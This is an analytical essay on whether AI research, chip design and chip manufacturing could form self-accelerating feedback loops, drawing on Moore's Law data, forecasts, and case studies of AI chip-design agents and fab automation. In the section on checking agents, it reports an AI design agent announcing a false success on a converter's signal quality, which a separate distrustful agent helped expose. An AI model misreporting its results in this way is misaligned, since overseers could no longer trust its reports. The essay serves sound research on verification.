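Bloom and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. If the research staff had stayed at its 1971 size, it could not have kept Moore's Law going.

The same numbers give a high value of r. The eighteenfold rise in research effort is about 4.2 doublings. Density doubled about 21.5 times in those 43 years, so each doubling of research effort went with about five doublings of density. Each doubling of density therefore made the next one only about 14% harder. If chips twice as dense could run twice as many AI researchers, each doubling of density would double the supply of researchers while making their work about 14% harder.

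Both readings are correct, because ideas are getting harder to find whenever b is above zero, but a closed loop accelerates as long as b is below a. *Must-Read*, a commentary from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, makes a related point, using a figure of 25 instead of 18. By the time of the study, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in 1970, so the next doubling would add 32 million times as much density as a doubling did then. Needing 25 times as many researchers for that is not obviously a sign that research is failing, and *Must-Read* also questions whether exponential growth is the right standard.

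The estimate does not depend much on which companies one counts. Bloom and colleagues tried narrower and broader definitions of chip research and found that effort rose by a factor of 8 to 26, which would put r between about 4.6 and 7. For Intel alone, effort rose by a factor of 347, which gives an r of about 2.5. But Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so its own growth is a poor measure of the problem's difficulty.

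Davidson and colleagues also start from an r of about 5, but for FLOP per dollar, which counts making chips cheaper as well as better. They then adjust it for a loop in which AI does the thinking. They assume that human thinking makes up 60% of the input to hardware research, and equipment and experiments the rest, which lowers r to 3. Better hardware can train more capable AI systems as well as run more of them, which roughly doubles r to 6. They then lower it to about 4 because chip designers have already found many of the easy improvements, and a little further because some experts think the present way of making chips is close to fundamental limits. They judge that this leaves r "comfortably above 1".

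The 60% is the weakest of these steps. It describes an industry in which thinking, equipment and experiments have grown together. If AI made thinking a thousand times more plentiful while the number of test wafers stayed the same, doubling thinking again would probably give much less than 60% of the benefit of doubling everything. The historical figure for r also looks too high for a loop that has to produce all of its own ideas, because chip research has borrowed from materials science and other fields whose researchers are not in the count. Bloom and his co-authors point out that such borrowing can't explain away their result, since it would make chip research look more productive than it was. Some of the fall in chip costs came from practice in manufacturing, not research.

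These corrections could bring r well below 5, but they would have to be very large to bring it below 1. The chip industry's record therefore favours acceleration, at least at first.

### Forethought's odds

Davidson and colleagues use estimates like these to give rough odds that each loop would accelerate even without the others, once AI has fully taken over its work. They put the odds at about 50% for the software loop, about 65% for the chip technology loop and about 80% for the chip production loop. They estimate about 75% for software and chip technology together, and about 90% for all three.

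Chip technology has the highest estimate of r, at about 4, but it gets lower odds than chip production, for which r may be only slightly above 1, because the evidence for the higher estimate is weaker. That estimate rests on a chain of guesses, while the case for chip production rests on the simple argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots. Software has the most varied evidence. Epoch's estimates of r range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for general problem solvers, with 1.4 for image recognition, and Forethought's overall estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

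The combined odds are higher because the loops help each other. If doubling the research effort doubles software quality r₁ times and chip quality r₂ times, then the number of AI researchers the system can support doubles r₁ + r₂ times. Two loops with r values of 0.6 and 0.7 would each slow down alone, but together they would accelerate. But the loops could also all fail for the same reason. Extra intelligence might not help research much, for instance because experiments already limit progress in most fields. If the three loops were independent, the chance that at least one could accelerate would be about 96%. Forethought's 90% is lower partly because of this shared risk.

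The odds leave out anything people might do to slow the loops, such as regulation or cultural resistance, so Forethought says the true likelihood of acceleration is lower. They are also conditional on full automation, so they are not the overall probability that acceleration will happen. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill present the work as a rough note and say they are less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

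### Chalmers and Thorstad

Philosophers have argued about the same assumption without using the equations. David Chalmers's *The Singularity* (2010) restated more carefully Good's argument that each machine could design a better one. The argument requires a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Without it, each gain could be smaller than the last. If a gain of 10% led to a gain of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, the whole series would raise intelligence by only about 21%. Chalmers thought returns were more likely to grow than to shrink at first. He argued that the difference in intelligence between Alan Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing could help design the computer and the average person could not.

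In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) disputes the assumption that the intelligence of self-improving machines would grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period. He cites the eighteenfold rise in the effort behind Moore's Law as evidence that good ideas become harder to find. He adds that a single slow step can hold up a whole process and that physical limits will eventually apply. Exponential growth in computing power has also often brought only linear gains in what computers can do, for instance in chess ratings. The Turing example compares only two people, which can't support a claim about a long series of machines.

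Thorstad is right about Turing, and the burden of proof should lie with anyone who predicts accelerating growth over many orders of magnitude. His evidence from Moore's Law is weaker. It shows that b is above zero, but his conclusion requires b to be above a, and the same data suggest the opposite. He could reply that r has to stay above 1 throughout the acceleration and that it tends to fall, which Forethought also accepts. The two sides would then disagree about how long the acceleration lasts, which forty years of chip data can't settle.

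The argument about linear gains depends on the scale used to measure them. A chess program's rating rises by equal steps as computing power multiplies, but each step multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor, so the same progress looks linear in rating and exponential in odds. Whether a loop speeds up depends on how much additional research each step makes possible.

Chalmers's argument also requires a weaker claim than the one Thorstad denies. If intelligence can be measured on a scale where percentages are meaningful, and each generation of machines were 10% more intelligent than the last, fifty generations would multiply intelligence by 117 without any acceleration. This could take fifty years or five centuries, because Chalmers's central argument doesn't specify how long each generation would take to build.

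### Is the feedback strong enough now?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how close the software loop is to accelerating by itself. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into one score. In the past, each additional point on this index has taken roughly 15% more effective compute. If that increase has to come entirely from better algorithms, and if 15% better algorithms take 15% more research, then a system that scores one point higher must make research 15% more productive for the next point to come as quickly. Above this threshold, progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips.

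They estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point, based on the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and the later Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Productivity would have had to increase more than ninefold to reach the threshold.

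Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, which would mean only 2–4% per point. Faster engineers also don't speed up research by the same amount, because research needs computing power for experiments too.

The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate, however. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so that r is 1. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If inputs still tripled, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7%, below the 9%. But inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown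 a hundredfold in six months. The conclusion that progress is not yet self-sustaining is reasonable but fragile, and the authors think the feedback is getting stronger.

Feedback below the threshold still speeds up progress. At 9% per point, each advance supplies a little over half of the research needed for the next, and people and additional chips have to supply the rest. If this continued, progress in the model would settle at somewhat more than twice its speed without the feedback.

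*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens after software research becomes fully automatic. In the model, several research sectors improve one another, and rising output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, full automation of software research and only 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, in the mathematical sense, within six years. This is compatible with the result for 2026, because the simulation starts from a degree of automation that nobody has reached.

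Neither study measures the hardware loop. Cunningham and his co-authors hold computing power fixed in their calculation and leave extending it to hardware research for later. They also discuss evidence that many improvements in AI algorithms work best at large scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until somebody has enough chips to benefit from it, so a software loop with a fixed stock of chips would stall however good its researchers became.

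## How much of chip design do AI systems do today?

AI has taken over more of chip design than of any other work in the hardware loop. AI systems can write and test the code that describes a chip's circuits, and help arrange the circuits on the silicon. People still decide what a chip is for and, on commercial chips, how its main parts fit together. AI agents have designed small processors almost by themselves, but nobody has yet manufactured an advanced chip that AI designed without human engineers.

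### The stages of design

Bringing a leading chip to market costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months, according to *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026). All three authors work at Verkor, a start-up that develops AI for chip design.

Chip design starts with a specification of what the chip must do, how fast, and on how much power. People still write this specification. OpenAI, for example, decided that its first chip should run trained AI models rather than train new ones.

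The next step is to choose the architecture, which sets how many arithmetic units and how much memory the chip has, and how data moves between them. Human engineers still make these decisions for commercial chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon* points out, although newer AI systems can propose and compare options. Architects also have to guess what programs people will run when the chip comes out years later. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment*, a 2026 position paper, treats this as the strongest objection to automating their job. It replies that people guess badly too, and that AI could compare thousands of candidate designs in weeks, so nobody would have to guess so far ahead. Faster design would not shorten manufacturing, however, which also takes months.

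Engineers then write the design as code, usually in a language such as Verilog. This code, known as RTL (register-transfer level), specifies which values the chip stores and how they change at each tick of its clock. It looks like software, and language models can write it. But they can make mistakes by treating it like ordinary software, because the lines of a program normally run one after another, while the circuits in a chip all work at once.

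Verification is the search for mistakes in a design before the fab makes the chip. Engineers write a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to a simulated chip and compares the outputs with those of a trusted model. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (Zang, Song and colleagues, 2025) puts verification at over 60% of the design cycle. A software company can fix a bug with an update, but a bug in a finished chip may require another tape-out, which can cost tens of millions of dollars. At Nvidia, thousands of engineers use billions of hours of computing a year on such tests, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Cadence unveils Autonomous Virtual Engineer for chip design* (2026). Better chips already speed up verification. Nvidia said in July 2026 that two widely used verification programs ran 1.5 times as fast on its Vera processors (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

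AI agents can now write testbenches, run them, and add tests for whatever the earlier ones missed, as in *AgentDV* (2026). They do better when people narrow the task. In *GarageWorks* (2026), an AI system filled in the missing parts of a proven test framework for two designs, and its code worked without changes. *GarageWorks* also describes generating a complete hardware test environment from scratch as unreliable, because language models may lack information about quirks that engineers discover by working with the hardware.

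In physical design, software turns the code into logic gates, places the gates on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Every signal has to arrive within one clock tick, which lasts two-thirds of a nanosecond at 1.5 GHz. If one path is too slow, engineers must move the gates or rewrite the code. Conventional programs have done most of the placing and routing for decades. AI can choose better settings for these programs and better positions for large blocks, and AI agents can now run the programs, read the timing reports and change the code.

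The last step is tape-out. On an advanced chip this commits so much money that companies leave the decision to people.

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for chip design software, and all three now advertise AI agents. Research on such agents has also grown quickly. *Agentic Electronic Design Automation* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) lists 115 systems, of which one dates from 2023, 25 from 2024, 46 from 2025 and 43 from the first eight months of 2026.

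A survey by Zang and colleagues grades the autonomy of design tools from 0 to 4. At level 2, AI improves individual steps while people run the process. At level 3, agents carry out whole tasks while people monitor them, and at level 4 people only state what they want. When the survey appeared, no language-model agents had taken an industrial-grade chip to tape-out without human help, and none have been publicly reported to do so since. Cadence claimed in June 2026 that its verification agent had reached "Level-5", but Zang's scale stops at 4, so such labels are hard to compare.

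### AlphaChip

Google's AlphaChip does one step of physical design, which is placing a chip's large blocks, such as memories. Their positions affect how long the wires must be. AlphaChip treats placement as a game in which it starts with an empty grid, adds one block at a time, and receives a score for the finished layout. Over many attempts, it learns which placements score well.

Google announced its AlphaChip layout method in 2020 and published it in *Nature* in 2021. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, from 2024, claims "superhuman" layouts in three generations of the TPU, Google's own AI chip. But people still did most of the design work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google unveils AlphaChip AI-assisted chip design technology*. The Decoder reported that AlphaChip placed ten blocks on the TPU v5e, with wires 3.2% shorter than human experts achieved, and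 25 blocks on the later Trillium chip.

Other researchers doubted that AlphaChip was better than older methods. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, compared Google's open-source code with several alternatives on public test chips. One alternative was a strengthened version of simulated annealing, a decades-old technique that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful changes over time. They measured the power, speed and area of the results with a commercial design tool.

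Google's researchers objected to a 2023 conference paper by Cheng and colleagues. In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) wrote that the critics had not run the method as published because they skipped pre-training, in which AlphaChip first practises on other layouts. They wrote that the critics also used a twentieth as many of the processes that gather experience and half as many GPUs, stopped training too early, and tested on designs unlike modern chips. Cheng and colleagues later revised their assessment to include the 2024 release of AlphaChip and Google's advice on pre-training. They say neither the benefits of pre-training nor the method's performance on larger designs has yet been confirmed.

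Google has used these layouts in real products, so they are at least good enough to manufacture. That doesn't show that an older method would have done worse with the same amount of computation. Either way, changing wire length by a few per cent in one stage of design has little effect on the hardware loop.

### Jalapeño

OpenAI used AI in more stages of designing Jalapeño, its first chip. In June, OpenAI (2026) announced that Jalapeño had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, possibly the fastest development of any advanced chip of its kind. It credited its own models with speeding up "parts of the design and optimization process". OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), published in August, adds that AI explored different ways to implement the design, shortened the measurement and verification cycle, and improved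 the arithmetic circuits.

Other accounts give a longer schedule. In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out in November 2025. Peddie (2026), in *OpenAI's Jalapeño*, gives the same length. This is compatible with the nine-month figure, which starts later, at the first RTL, according to *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), ServeTheHome's report on the conference where OpenAI presented the chip. The architecture dates back to late 2024, so the nine months leave out the hiring and much of the architecture work, which people remained responsible for.

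At the conference, OpenAI compared some of its AI-assisted circuits with versions by human engineers. According to Tom's Hardware, a multiplier for 16-bit numbers improved by 56%, a block that multiplies and adds 4-bit numbers by 21%, and a 32-bit accumulator, which keeps running totals, by 10%. The units that do the chip's matrix arithmetic became 10% smaller and its vector units 8% smaller. The whole chip improves by less than the multiplier does. If the matrix and vector units filled half of the chip, for example, the savings would free 4–5% of its area.

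Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so it is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. Shan and colleagues take the short schedule as evidence that AI accelerates chip design, but they also credit OpenAI's spending, its pragmatic choices and a very capable team. Broadcom, an experienced chip designer, helped turn the design into silicon.

Outsiders have checked Jalapeño's performance more thoroughly than AI's part in its design. OpenAI reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much AI work per watt as Nvidia's earlier Blackwell systems, based on each chip's rated power. Shan and his co-authors watched some of these tests in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that the models' answers were as accurate as on Nvidia chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and the visitors did not run the full set of tests. They consider Nvidia's newer Rubin a fairer comparison, and found that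 Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Rubin and about the same output per dollar. OpenAI is the only source for the circuit gains and the claim that AI shortened the schedule.

AI also writes software for the finished chip. OpenAI says that AI-written code for selected parts of one language model ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as code by human experts.

### Design Conductor

Verkor's Design Conductor covers every stage between the specification and tape-out. It consists of language-model agents that write code, run design tools and store notes in a shared memory. Krishna and colleagues gave it a 219-word description of a small processor based on RISC-V, an open standard for processor instructions. Within 12 hours it produced several complete layouts. The best reached 1.48 GHz in the design tools' analysis, below the 1.6 GHz in the specification, and performed about as well as a cheap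 Intel processor from 2011.

The agents began with a written proposal and worked through test cases on it one clock tick at a time. They wrote each module together with its testbench, assembled the processor, and compared its behaviour with Spike, a standard RISC-V simulator. In one test the processor stored a value in the wrong place. An agent turned the record of the simulation into a table, searched it with a script, and found that the processor had carried out instructions after a jump that it should have discarded. Once the test programs ran correctly, the agents worked on timing, which led them to build a faster multiplier.

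The agents were weaker at architecture. One wrongly concluded that fewer lines of dependent code would make a circuit faster. Timing reports from the design tools revealed such errors, but fixing them took more computing. The agents also needed measurable targets. When the specification set no limit on the average number of clock ticks per instruction, they sometimes produced a much slower processor. Krishna and colleagues conclude that experienced architects will still have to guide such systems.

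Verkor did not have the processor manufactured. The layout follows ASAP7, an academic set of design rules that imitates a 7-nanometre process but doesn't match any real fab's. The processor is less than a tenth of a millimetre across, not counting its cache memory. Some people in the industry suspected that the language models had seen open-source RISC-V designs in training. Verkor calls this objection "specious".

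The second version gives Verkor a better answer. In *Design Conductor 2.0* (May 2026), Krishna, Krishna and Chin described a chip design for TurboQuant, a Google algorithm that compresses the data a language model keeps in memory while it runs. They knew of no existing hardware for it that the agents could have copied. In about 80 hours, the agents chose the structure, wrote and tested the code, and fitted the design, running at the requested 125 MHz, to an FPGA (field-programmable gate array), a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after it leaves the factory. The design has 5,129 arithmetic units and took 12 times as much AI computing as the earlier processor.

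The testing was limited. The agents simulated the design with data from a small language model, but Verkor's servers could handle a context of only 64 tokens (short pieces of text). Krishna and his co-authors say better equipment would allow 32,000. They also found that human review had become the main bottleneck. Verkor reported all these results itself, but it has promised to publish the code of the first processor so that others can rebuild it.

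### Redwood

Architect Labs, a start-up that raised $24 million in June 2026, claims the most autonomy for its AI system. *Redwood* (2026) describes a chip design for running AI models in machines such as robots. Two human architects wrote a high-level specification, and the system produced everything else in under two weeks, including the RTL, the testbenches, mathematical proofs about the design, and the software to run on it. When the specification changed, the system could test the new version and have it running in less than 48 hours.

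On an AMD FPGA, Redwood operates at 250 MHz and can run language models with several billion parameters. This is better evidence than a simulation because it shows that the logic works in physical hardware. But Architect Labs has not taped out the design, and an FPGA can't show whether a custom layout would meet its speed and power targets.

Architect Labs says Redwood would do 3.4 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. Buntz (2026), in *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*, points out that the Nvidia figure was measured directly, while Redwood's is a projection, based on measurements from the FPGA, of how the chip would perform if Samsung made it on an 8-nanometre process. Nvidia has announced a faster successor to the Jetson for the first half of 2027.

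The tests reached 95% coverage in every block. Coverage is the share of a checklist of behaviours and lines of code that the tests exercise. A bug could still be in the other 5%, or in a case missing from the checklist.

Architect Labs also reports that a language model running on Redwood helped design the next version. This would be a small example of the chip technology loop, and the company calls it only "an early step". No one has independently confirmed this or the rest of the design process.

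### Who checks the agents?

An AI system that writes both a design and its tests can make the same mistake in both. *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (Yoshioka, 2026) describes an experiment that shows this danger. Three AI agents were each asked to design an analogue-to-digital converter, a circuit that turns a voltage into a number. The first received notes and drawings from an earlier human design and finished in 18.9 hours without help. The second started from scratch and took 26.8 hours, with help from a stronger model. The third also started from scratch and missed the performance target, despite help from the stronger model and a person.

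Even the first agent reported a false success along the way. It gave a signal quality of 67 decibels, above the required 60, but its software had mishandled the interference between neighbouring wires, and the correct figure was 57.7. A separate AI agent, which Yoshioka had told to distrust the designers and repeat their checks, helped uncover the error. The designer then rearranged the circuit and reached 63.7 decibels. These results come from simulations that leave out noise and small differences between components.

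The experiment relied on a process kit that anyone may use. Fabs usually provide commercial kits under non-disclosure agreements, so engineers can't share them with an AI model in the cloud. When Yoshioka tried a commercial kit with two models on his university's servers, the better one passed five of six tasks. Neither model could find the cause of a fault from its symptoms. Large chip companies have an advantage here, and Nvidia already trains specialised models on its own designs and documents.

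Mathematical proofs are a stricter check than tests. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed AI agents that designed a small neural-network chip and verified each layer of the system to a stated standard. The project went from empty code repositories to tape-out in five weeks. It used a community shuttle, which splits the cost of manufacturing among many small designs. Someone still has to check that the theorems describe what the chip should do.

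### What would instant design be worth?

Ricursive Intelligence, founded by Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini of the AlphaChip team, wants to automate the whole chip design process. Its investor Sequoia Capital, in *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence*, imagines design taking days instead of two to three years. So far, Ricursive has released only a language model. Ricursive's *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* reports that the model cost $32 million in total to develop and beat much larger American open models on a programming test. The company uses a private version in its chip design platform, but it has not shown a chip or published measurements of the design time saved.

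Suppose that Ricursive, or anyone else, succeeded completely. As an illustration, assume that a new generation of chips arrives every 24 months and that design takes 9 of them. With instant design, the next generation would arrive after 15 months, so the cycle would be shorter by

9 / 24 = 37.5%

and generations would follow one another 1.6 times as fast. Verkor predicts that systems like its own will cut the design of the most complex chips to between three and six months. Three months would bring the cycle down to 18 months, a saving of 25%.

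The 24-month figure is an assumption, but Jalapeño's schedule is similar. Its designers needed nine months from the first RTL to tape-out in November 2025, and OpenAI plans to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, about 13 months after tape-out. Design would then take 9 of 22 months, or 41%.

The result depends on what counts as design. If design took 16 of the 24 months, as in the longer account of Jalapeño, instant design would make the cycle three times as fast. But those 16 months include hiring a team, which OpenAI doesn't have to repeat for every chip. Companies also work on several generations at once, and OpenAI was well into its second chip before it had deployed the first. When generations overlap like this, faster design would bring each new idea to market sooner without necessarily making new generations more frequent.

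## How close are chip factories to building and running themselves?

After tape-out, a fab turns the finished design into chips. In a leading fab, machines already do nearly all the routine work of carrying and processing wafers. People maintain the machines, work out why chips fail and install every new tool. Samsung and other chipmakers are aiming for "autonomous" fabs, with few or no people on the floor, by 2030. Such a fab would still need people to build it and thousands of outside companies to supply it.

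### A wafer's path through the fab

Making an advanced chip takes more than 1,000 process steps, according to *馬斯克的晶片豪賭* (蔡, 2026), a sceptical column about Elon Musk's chip plans by a finance lecturer in Taiwan. Most of these steps belong to a cycle of depositing a film, printing a pattern and etching, which repeats for each of the chip's dozens of layers. A template called a photomask carries each layer's pattern, and a coating of photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, protects parts of the film from etching. Other tools clean and measure the result. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres.

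The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, said in 2021 that a wafer spends about 12 weeks in a fab on average, or 14 to 20 weeks for advanced chips. Testing the chips and packaging them (mounting them in protective cases and connecting them) takes about six more weeks. A wafer that goes through 1,000 steps in 14 weeks averages one step every 2.4 hours, including time spent waiting for a free machine.

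People hardly touch the wafers during this time. Small vehicles hanging from ceiling rails carry sealed boxes of up to 25 wafers around the fab. Software assigns each box to a tool, and a robot arm inside the tool takes out the wafers one by one. Fabs adopted this system widely when they moved to 30-centimetre wafers in the early 2000s, partly because full boxes were heavy and partly because people shed skin and dust, which ruin chips.

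### What people still do

Much of the remaining manual work is maintenance. The gases and plasmas that etch a wafer also wear away the inside of the tool's chamber and leave deposits there. Technicians have to open the chamber, clean it, replace worn parts and run test wafers before production can start again. A fab contains hundreds of tools of many models, so these jobs vary much more than carrying boxes of wafers.

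Engineers also have to find out why chips fail. The share of chips that work is called the yield, and long processes make it very sensitive to small errors. Suppose that a chip works only if all 1,000 steps succeed, and that each step succeeds 99.9% of the time. The yield is then

0.999^1000 ≈ 37%

If each step in a 1,000-step process succeeds 99.99% of the time and faults are independent, the whole process succeeds about 90% of the time. Real faults are not independent, but the example shows why engineers spend years removing rare ones. The cause of a fault may also occur hundreds of steps before the test that reveals it.

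People in the industry consider reaching good yields harder than building the fab. A person familiar with TSMC told the Korea Economic Daily that a single defect, or a difference of a few seconds in one step, can affect yield, according to 聯合新聞網's *磨練30年後再來吧！專家看衰馬斯克晶片壯志 直言高良率比上火星還難*. A Samsung official said that tuning the equipment for mass production takes at least 30 years. Both were discussing a possible competitor. Thirty years can't be a fixed requirement, since established chipmakers bring new processes up to good yields much faster, but those companies start with decades of experience, much of it in their engineers' heads.

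A strike at Samsung in the spring of 2026 gave a rough idea of how much fabs depend on their staff. Output fell by more than half on the foundry lines, which make chips to other companies' designs, but by only 18% in the more automated memory fabs, according to Clubic's *Samsung a trouvé la solution aux grèves dans ses usines de mémoire* (2026). This doesn't mean that a memory fab could run at 82% without people, because some staff may have stayed at work, and a fab can put off maintenance for a few days but not for a year.

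### The plans for 2030

Samsung has talked about fabs without workers since 2023 and began with packaging. Clubic reports that on the packaging lines Samsung has converted, production staff fell by about 85%, equipment failures by almost 90%, and overall efficiency more than doubled. These are Samsung's own figures, and they cover only some of its packaging lines and none of its wafer fabs. If the staff reduction held everywhere, the same number of workers could run 1 / 0.15 = 6.7 times as many lines, but further growth would still require more workers.

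In June 2026 Samsung opened a data-sharing platform to more than 60 of its equipment suppliers. Until then it had kept even error codes inside the factory for security, so a supplier had to send a technician when a machine broke down. Suppliers can now diagnose faults remotely. Samsung plans to develop the platform into an AI system for running the factory, according to TechNews' *不再讓工會罷工掐脖子，三星攜手夥伴發展無人晶圓廠架構* (2026). For now, people still diagnose the faults, but some of them do it from the supplier's building instead of Samsung's. Counting only the people on the factory floor would make this change look like automation.

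SK Hynix, the other large South Korean memory maker, announced at an Nvidia conference in March 2026 that it aims to have an autonomous fab by 2030. Its vice-president Do Seung-yong argued that building new fabs would not be enough to meet demand for AI memory. He described a fab with three parts (김, 2026, *SK하이닉스 “엔비디아와 자율형 팹 구축*). "Operation AI" would take over decisions that engineers now make, and Do said it had already halved the time for maintenance and defect analysis. "Physical AI" would control the overhead vehicles and mobile robots, and SK Hynix expects it to cut the stock of spare parts by about 30%. The third part, a simulated copy of the fab, would let engineers test changes without stopping production.

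Halving repair time doesn't remove the need for a technician. According to 아시아경제's *SK하이닉스 "2030년까지 '자율형 팹' 구축"…엔비디아 플랫폼으로 'AI 두뇌' 만든다* (2026), Do described physical AI partly as a way to extend automation to areas that still depend heavily on people.

Clubic adds that TSMC and Intel are also aiming for autonomous fabs around 2030. Foundries are probably harder to automate than memory fabs, because they make many different designs, while memory fabs make a few designs in huge numbers.

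Some of the basic equipment is still missing. In November 2026, four years before the target date, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron were reportedly still working on common charging standards for the mobile robots in their fabs (Chen, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron forge rare alliance*). With a common standard, a charger could serve robots from any manufacturer (Uko, 2026, *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*). The three companies are fierce competitors and would hardly cooperate on this unless they expected to use many such robots.

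### The machines that make the chips

A fab that ran without people would still have to buy its tools, and an EUV machine is probably the hardest to make. It produces extreme ultraviolet light by firing about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second through a vacuum. A laser hits each droplet once to flatten it and again to turn it into a glowing plasma. Glass lenses would absorb this light, so the machine directs it with mirrors, which the German company Zeiss polishes to an accuracy of less than a nanometre.

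ASML counts more than 100,000 parts in an EUV machine and buys from about 5,000 suppliers. Trumpf, which makes the laser, counts 457,329 parts in the laser alone. ASML evidently counts some complete assemblies as single parts, so neither number is a reliable guide to what a self-copying factory would need to make.

ASML delivered 44 EUV machines in 2024. The machines cost about $400 million each, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says ASML and other critical semiconductor equipment suppliers will expedite* (2026), although older models cost less. Chipmakers usually order them at least a year ahead. The newest model ships in about 250 crates, and about 250 engineers need around six months to assemble it at the fab.

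Fabs also buy etching, coating and measuring tools, mostly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan. These companies have their own long supply chains for bearings, pumps, valves, sensors and lasers.

Chip factories also depend on materials that are hard to purify or come from few suppliers. The silicon for wafers has to be about 99.999999999% pure. Manufacturers melt it in crucibles lined with very pure quartz, most of which comes from a few mines around Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene temporarily stopped work there in September 2024. A handful of Japanese companies make most of the photoresist for EUV lithography. A self-copying fab would need such materials supplied from outside, as "vitamin parts".

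### How long it takes to build a fab

TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, according to 蔡. Build times vary considerably between countries. *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021), by John VerWey of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares fabs built between 1990 and 2020. Exyte, an engineering company that builds fabs, has published its own typical figures. TSMC has built advanced fabs in both Taiwan and the United States, so build times in those two countries can be compared more directly.

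| | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| VerWey's average, 1990–2020 | 654 days (about 21 months) | 736 days (about 24 months) |
| Exyte's typical figure | 19 months | 38 months |
| TSMC, from start of construction to volume production | about 28 months (Fab 18, first phase, 2018–2020) | about 43 months (first Arizona fab, 2021–2024) |

The rows don't all measure the same thing, and VerWey's averages include older and simpler fabs. He found that American build times had grown to 918 days, or 30 months, in the 2010s.

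TSMC took about 15 months longer to build a factory in Arizona than in Taiwan, although it had already mastered the manufacturing process. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of workers who could install the equipment, and sent experienced technicians from Taiwan. A large part of the build time therefore depends on skilled labour, permits and practice. Capable robots could supply the labour and share what they learn. This is the best reason to think that automation would shorten construction, but nobody has yet shown robots doing this work. Construction crews use cranes and excavators, but people weld the pipes for ultra-pure gases, pull the cables, fit out the cleanrooms and connect the tools.

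### Robots on assembly lines

Finished chips still have to go into servers, and a chip production loop also needs factories that build robots. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to assemble industrial robots since 2001, in a factory that can run for up to 30 days without supervision, according to press reports. The work suits robots because Fanuc makes large numbers of similar machines and can design parts that are easy for a robot to handle, but the factory doesn't make the chips that go inside the machines.

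Servers are harder for robots to assemble because they contain flexible cables and many small connectors. In June 2025 Reuters reported that Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, planned to use humanoid robots at a new factory in Houston. Foxconn was training them to pick up and place objects, insert cables and do assembly work.

Measured results are easier to find for a car factory. In November 2025 the robot maker Figure reported that its humanoids had loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The work took about 1,250 hours, or 50 seconds per part, and Figure said the forearm was the component that failed most often. Its standard for the job was to place more than 99% of parts correctly. That may be good enough when a person can step in, but it is far too low for long unattended jobs. If a server had 100 connections and a robot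 got each one right 99% of the time, it would finish only 37% of servers without a mistake.

Figure, which supplied all these numbers, also plans to have its humanoids help build more humanoids.

### Which links are furthest from closure?

Automation has gone furthest where factories repeat the same task most often. A large fab processes tens of thousands of wafers a month, and each wafer goes through the same few kinds of step many times. This repetition justifies the cost of special robots and produces plenty of data for training AI. Maintenance is less regular. ASML builds only 44 EUV machines a year, and a construction company may build a particular kind of fab only once. Products further up the supply chain are made in smaller numbers, which weakens the case for automating their production.

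A hardware loop would have to automate these rare jobs too, because they determine how quickly it can add fabs. If a fab ran with no staff, its owner would save on wages and could perhaps raise the fab's output, but would still have to wait for people to build the next fab and its tools.

General-purpose robots could make automation worthwhile for machines that aren't built by the thousand, if the robots could learn a new job from a manual and a few demonstrations. A skill learned at one toolmaker could also be copied to robots at another. Polishing mirrors for EUV machines and raising the yield of a new process would probably be among the last jobs to be automated, since both rely on years of unwritten experience and slow physical tests. Repairing etching tools may be automated earlier, because fabs do it constantly and can record every repair.

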